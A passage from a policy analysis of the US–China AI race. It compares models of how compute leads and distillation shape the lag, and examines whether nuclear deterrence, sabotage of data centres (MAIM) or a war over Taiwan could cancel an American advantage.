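Abiri (2025) takes the opposite view in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He argues that AI capabilities spread so quickly that a lead disappears before anyone can use it, so no country should give up safety rules to get ahead. His main evidence is that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. But a gap in benchmark scores is a poor measure of how many months behind China is, and on Epoch AI's index its lag in autumn 2026 was still close to the average since 2023.

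Gan's model has room for both views. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes a fixed share of the gap each month:

Follower's speed = own research + δ × gap

The further behind it is, the more it can learn from the leader. If the leader moves at a constant speed, the lag settles where the two sides' speeds match:

Lag in months = (1 − follower's own speed ÷ leader's speed) ÷ δ

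Gan's calibration sets δ, the diffusion rate, at 10.6% a month. If each side's own research were proportional to its compute, the follower's lag would settle at 7.5 months for a ratio of five to one and 8.8 months for 16 to one. Diffusion would keep the lag from exceeding 9.4 months, however few chips the follower had, at least until feedback made the leader accelerate.

These lags are close to the measured ones, but that isn't evidence for the model, because Gan chose δ to reproduce a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time. Both figures came from the AI Futures Project's judgment.

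If the leader stopped completely, the follower would take 12 months to catch up. This is twice its six-month lag because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer, and it has to do the last part itself. Compute matters a great deal here. A follower that was also six months behind but had as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months, even without copying anything. If both sides paused, the follower's potential catch-up time would shrink from 12 months to 5.7 over two years because its stock of chips would keep growing.

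In the model, halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to the follower's catch-up time, cutting the speed of its own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3. Preventing distillation and controlling chips act on different parts of the follower's progress. Because these policies aren't equally difficult, the figures don't show that preventing distillation is a better use of effort than controlling chips.

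Some people in the industry have expected leads to become permanent. Amadori and colleagues quote a prediction in an Anthropic pitch deck that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. The steady lag through late 2026 neither supports nor refutes this yet, since the prediction was about later generations of models.

### Ferguson on resources and organisation

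All these models reduce each side to one or two numbers. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026) is an essay rather than a formal model, and puts more weight on how each side uses its resources. Charles Ferguson is a technology investor and film-maker who discloses holdings in Nvidia and many AI start-ups.

He argues that, leaving nuclear weapons aside, military power will depend on four things: the capacity to make drones, AI and its infrastructure, data to train military systems, and the political and organisational ability to use them all. Other things being equal, he thinks AI strongly favours major powers over smaller ones. He expects huge drone forces controlled by AI models in large data centres to replace today's improvised ones, much as a few large companies took over the early internet.

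But other things are rarely equal. Ferguson says the United States lost a war against Iran that it should have won, because it had neither large drone forces nor defences against drones. Russia has a far larger population, economy and army than Ukraine but couldn't defeat it. He attributes both results to obsolete institutions. The Pentagon's plan for 300,000 drones by 2027 amounts, by his account, to about a twentieth of Ukraine's production.

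On this view, a five-to-one lead in compute is only part of one of the four factors. America has better AI and more experience of war. China leads in drones, and Ferguson thinks it has fewer outdated institutions, but it has little combat data because it last fought a war in 1979. He doesn't say which country has the overall advantage.

Ferguson's argument is hard to test because he can credit the stronger side's resources when it wins and blame its organisation when it loses. His examples are good evidence that a large advantage can be wasted, but they do little to show that AI favours large powers. He also expects all drones to carry their own powerful AI. If they do, central data centres may matter less than he suggests.

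### Which evidence would help?

| Model | Main assumption | Result at five to one | What would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest formula | Only the ratio of effort and m matter | The larger side wins 69% to 96% of the time | Many comparable contests with known resources |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Cutting corners can replace ability, and luck plays no part | The follower loses, but adds to the risk if it is close | Laboratories that test less when a rival gets closer |
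| Feedback without copying | Speed depends on a side's own models and chips | A six-month lag grows to almost a year | A lag that lengthens as AI does more research |
| Gan, with diffusion | The follower closes a fixed share of the gap each month | The lag settles at seven or eight months | A lag that hardly responds to the compute ratio |
| Ferguson | Drones, data and organisation matter as much as AI | Better organisation can cancel the advantage | Wars in which the better-organised side had less compute |

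The next two years may help show whether the model in the third row or the one in the fourth is more accurate. If the ratio between the leading projects doubles from seven to 14, the lag eventually grows by six months in the model without copying, but by less than one month in the model with diffusion.

Washington restricted rented chips in the same year that American companies cracked down on distillation, so if the lag grows in 2027, it will be hard to tell which was responsible. Comparing developers would be more informative than comparing countries. If the crackdown matters more, ByteDance, which has banned distillation, should gain on Chinese rivals that rely on it. If the chip shortage matters more, the developers that depended most on rented chips, including ByteDance, should fall behind.

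## Could nuclear weapons, sabotage or a war over Taiwan cancel the advantage?

Nuclear weapons would probably stop the United States from turning a lead of a few months in AI into lasting dominance over China. They give China much less protection against a limited defeat, such as losing a war over Taiwan. Sabotage could slow the leading American laboratories, but China would have to destroy most of those laboratories' chips to erase their lead. A war that stopped Taiwanese chip production would cut off most of the supply of new chips to both countries, and would probably leave the United States with five to eight times as much compute as China.

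### A lead of months against a nuclear power

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the boldest version of the claim. Amadori and colleagues quote his 2024 essays, *Situational Awareness*, in which he writes that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because AI could go from roughly human level to far above it in that time. He thinks the resulting military advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents", partly because robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

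*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for example by using a cyberweapon that wrecks their infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also overcome their nuclear weapons and decide their fate. The paper compares a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But the Aztecs, unlike a nuclear-armed rival, had no way to destroy their attacker's cities, so the comparison leaves out the hard part, which is overcoming the rival's ability to retaliate.

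Only the second level amounts to a decisive strategic advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) points out that to provide one, superintelligence would have to undermine a nuclear power's threat to retaliate. It adds that if AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leader might not gain a decisive military advantage.

### What a disarming strike requires

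Nuclear deterrence rests on the second strike, a country's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists what an attacker would have to do, all at nearly the same time, to take that ability away:

- Stop the enemy from launching its missiles on warning, before the attacker's weapons land.
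- Find and destroy its submarines.
- Find and destroy its mobile launchers, which are large trucks that carry missiles.
- Destroy all its missile silos.
- Intercept whatever survives.
- Overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

To see how well the attacker would have to do, suppose the defender has 300 warheads, each with the same independent chance of surviving the attack and then getting past missile defences.

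| Destroyed before launch (illustrative) | Intercepted in flight | Warheads expected to land | Chance that none lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 15 | Almost zero |
| 95% | 90% | 1.5 | 22% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99% | 99% | 0.03 | 97% |

In practice, an attacker would miss warheads in groups, because one missile submarine can carry as many as 200. Missing a single submarine could leave the attacker facing a large part of the arsenal.

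Experts disagree about whether a nuclear first strike has to destroy every enemy weapon to be useful. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, described the two main views in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Most academics think that a strike which left 10% of Russian or Chinese weapons intact would still be a catastrophe for the attacker, so destroying 90% of them instead of 50% gains it little. The US government has long held that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On that view, an AI lead could strengthen American threats well before it made a disarming strike safe.

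### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest target. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for them, and modern submarines make very little noise. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. Pimpale proposes large satellite constellations that would use radar to spot submarines' wakes and lasers to detect hulls within 200 metres of the surface. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine.

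Specialists are more doubtful that new technology will make submarines easy to find. Sanchez, in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. He found only one real but modest improvement, the use of AI to process passive sonar. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, notes that the same sensors and drones can protect submarines from their pursuers. This matters for China because its submarines generally stay close to home. According to Winter-Levy, Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

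History gives some reason for caution about such forecasts. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Its tracking was never good enough for a disarming strike, but the Soviet Union was slow to adapt.

AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training the software. Software that narrowed down a launcher's position would reduce the area an attacker had to bombard. But the defender's best responses are cheap, such as hanging netting over roads, building decoys or driving the launchers faster. None of these needs advanced AI, so a large disadvantage in compute wouldn't prevent China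 from using them.

### Stopping the warheads that survive

Missile defence has to track objects moving at about 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys and destroy all the warheads within half an hour. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years. It might stop North Korea's missiles, but it would not stop an arsenal the size of Russia's.

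Pimpale thinks AI could change the economics of missile defense. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can always afford more missiles than the defender can stop. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, because so much of it goes to design, testing and paperwork. In his example, the interceptor then costs $100,000, but that is a hundredfold reduction. A tenfold reduction would bring it down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. The richer country might still win at that price, but it would have to outspend its rival.

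Even the tenfold cost reduction is optimistic given Pimpale's evidence, which comes from the accounts of two American rocket companies. Research, development and administration make up between 49% and 69% of the companies' spending. If AI did all of this work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, production would also have to become three to five times cheaper. Pimpale expects production to become somewhat cheaper, since it includes a good deal of engineering and the price of parts partly reflects the cost of developing them.

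### Acting before the rival responds

The claim about a lead of months depends on how fast AI progress turns into usable weapons and how fast the rival adapts. Satellites, undersea sensors and interceptors take years to build, and the rival can see many of them being put in place. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a new radar constellation in 2028. Its lead in late 2026 was about six or seven months, which is too short for such projects unless AI also makes construction much faster.

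A breakthrough in software would be more dangerous, because China might not know that AI had suddenly allowed the United States to find Chinese launchers in data it already had. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to disrupt nuclear command networks, if only by delaying the order to retaliate. But nuclear powers have planned for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if the national command appeared to have been destroyed.

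The attacker also can't rehearse the attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who took part in the same interview, doubts that a president would trust an AI system to have found every Chinese nuclear weapon. According to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, the political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat even superintelligence. But nobody can say in advance which countermeasures would still work if AI progress gave the leader decades of military research in a year.

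Short of that, a large advantage in resources doesn't let one nuclear power dictate to another. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, and they still can't force it to concede on matters it cares about. Between nuclear powers, the side willing to run more risk often prevails. Nuclear weapons protect China's territory and government better than they protect Chinese forces in a distant or limited war, where both sides would have reasons to keep the fighting conventional.

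Deterrence can also become more dangerous without failing. A government that fears losing its ability to retaliate may build more warheads, disperse its launchers or give junior officers the authority to launch. Each step makes its weapons harder to eliminate and an accident more likely. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to launch in a crisis.

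### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect states to wait and see whether their nuclear weapons still work. A rival that builds superintelligence and controls it is a threat to them, and so is a rival that builds it and loses control. They therefore expect states to disable any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. Knowing this, nobody would attempt one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, and describe a ladder of possible attacks:

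1. Spying on a laboratory's staff, messages and buildings.
2. Secretly tampering with training data or parameters, or making chips fail more often.
3. Openly attacking data centres and their power plants with malware.
4. Bombing them.
5. Attacking many data centres at once, or threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues say that no defence can currently protect one above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long and could cost several hundred billion dollars, and it would not stop hackers or disloyal staff from getting in. Secret sabotage is even easier, because training runs often go wrong on their own, so engineers might not suspect an attack.

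But secrecy also weakens the threat. A laboratory that blames its failed run on bad luck loses time but is not deterred from trying again. To deter it, the saboteur has to reveal the sabotage, which invites retaliation.

Dangerous AI projects are also harder to detect than missiles, because a data centre that trains a dangerous model looks much like one that serves chatbots, and a better algorithm may leave no visible trace. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would examine a project's code and report only whether it broke the rules. Inspections would require cooperation from states that are threatening each other.

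It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. AI improves in many small steps, and no single one is obviously a bid for dominance. China would have to attack immediately if it set the threshold at any American lead, and might be too late if it waited for proof of superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining thresholds among the problems that have no tidy technical solution. They also say that MAIM already describes the situation between the AI powers, yet American laboratories kept expanding through 2026.

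The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against Racing to AGI*, see some promise in deterrence but doubt it could do more than slow AI down. They warn that if laboratories became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the only threat left would be missile strikes. A strike on the American interior would probably need long-range missiles, and the US government might not know whether they carried nuclear warheads until they landed.

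### Does the side with less compute have more reason to act early?

Pimpale argues that sabotage works only before the gap becomes overwhelming, because after that the leader will already have its most capable models. A treaty is unlikely, since the leader has little reason to sign one that benefits only the follower. In the original *AI 2027* scenario, China's leaders consider invading or blockading Taiwan in response to the American lead in compute.

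It is much less clear whether fear alone would make China attack. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that China's leaders may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, and that it would use one to destroy their state. If they gave each of these a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, the chance of all three would be one in eight. They would weigh that against the risk of nuclear war now. Analysts disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is. Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and a RAND team led by Burdette at the low end.

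They suggest that the United States could lower the danger by credibly promising not to threaten its rivals' survival. Rivals would find such a promise hard to believe, because the United States would be more tempted to break it as its power grew, and a later president might have different aims.

If the two sides attacked each other's data centres, the side with more data centres would also have the advantage. The starting figures for these cases are 32 million H100-equivalents in the United States in late 2026 and 4.6 million available to Chinese users.

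| Losses (illustrative) | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 million | 4.6 million | 7 to 1 |
| Each loses half | 16 million | 2.3 million | 7 to 1 |
| Each loses 2 million | 30 million | 2.6 million | 12 to 1 |
| Only the United States loses 2 million | 30 million | 4.6 million | 6.5 to 1 |

Losing a site the size of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, would remove 1% of American compute but 6.5% of China's. A Chinese project that pooled most of the country's chips in a few large clusters would increase this vulnerability by giving an attacker a few obvious targets.

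Destroying chips is also an inefficient way to erase a lead in models. Halving a laboratory's compute shortens its lead by only about three months, so erasing a lead of six and a half months would mean destroying three-quarters of its chips. China would slow its own developers if it stopped the release of the American models they learn from. A well-timed attack on one crucial training run could do more, but the attacker would need to know which run was crucial.

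### What a war over Taiwan would do to supply

Most of TSMC's plants are in Taiwan, and both countries depend on them. Before the November 2026 rule, the Institute for Progress forecast that China's stock would grow by about 4.2 million H100-equivalents between autumn 2026 and 2027, with only about 0.9 million of these made in China. Nearly all the rest would be American designs made by TSMC. American companies depend on Taiwan even more, though without it they would still have TSMC's plant in Arizona and whatever Intel could produce.

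A blockade could stop shipments but leave the plants intact, so supply could restart after a settlement. Fighting would probably destroy many of the plants. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post by a writer who claims no expertise on China, cites an estimate that other companies would then take 20 months to catch up with TSMC. It also cites a much worse estimate, which the writer reports as world microprocessor production falling to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The writer doubts that China would gain much by capturing the plants, since a good part of TSMC's lead comes from its engineers' knowledge.

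The effect on the compute ratio depends on how much of its new supply each side loses. Suppose that in the year after October 2026, the United States would add 45 million H100-equivalents in peacetime and China would add 4 million. These are round numbers based on earlier growth, and the losses in the table are assumptions.

| Case | US adds | China adds | Ratio after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No war | 45 million | 4 million | 9 to 1 |
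| Both lose all new supply | 0 | 0 | 7 to 1 |
| Both lose 90% | 4.5 million | 0.4 million | 7.3 to 1 |
| The US loses 90%, China 75% | 4.5 million | 1 million | 6.5 to 1 |
| The same, and China loses its rented chips | 4.5 million | 1 million | 8 to 1 |
| The US loses everything, China half | 0 | 2 million | 4.8 to 1 |

In peacetime, yearly output matters more than the existing stock, because the stock more than doubles in a year. In a war like this, new supply nearly stops and each side has to fight with the chips it already has. Equal percentage losses therefore leave the ratio roughly unchanged. Unequal losses help China, but even in the last row, if American supply never recovered and Chinese output grew by half every year, China would take about five years to catch up. Both sides would also have to keep ageing chips running without replacements.

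The United States would lose much more compute in absolute terms. In the fourth row, it ends the year with 36.5 million H100-equivalents instead of 77 million, so its AI companies would have less than half the compute they had planned on. China would have 5.6 million instead of 8.6 million. A Chinese government that cared only about the ratio would have some reason to start such a war early, before the gap widened, but China would still be at a disadvantage, though a smaller one, and the world would have far fewer chips.

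China may well decide about Taiwan for reasons other than AI. The forum post's author thinks a war could easily come before either government takes very advanced AI seriously. When the post appeared, users of the prediction market Manifold put the chance of an invasion at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The author thought the 22% figure was a bit high.

A settlement might change the ratio more than the fighting would. The author suggests that China could use a blockade to demand looser export controls, or even access to TSMC's technology. If the fourth case ended with China buying three million H200s, the number CFR once considered for a single year, China's total would rise to 8.6 million and the ratio would fall to about four to one.
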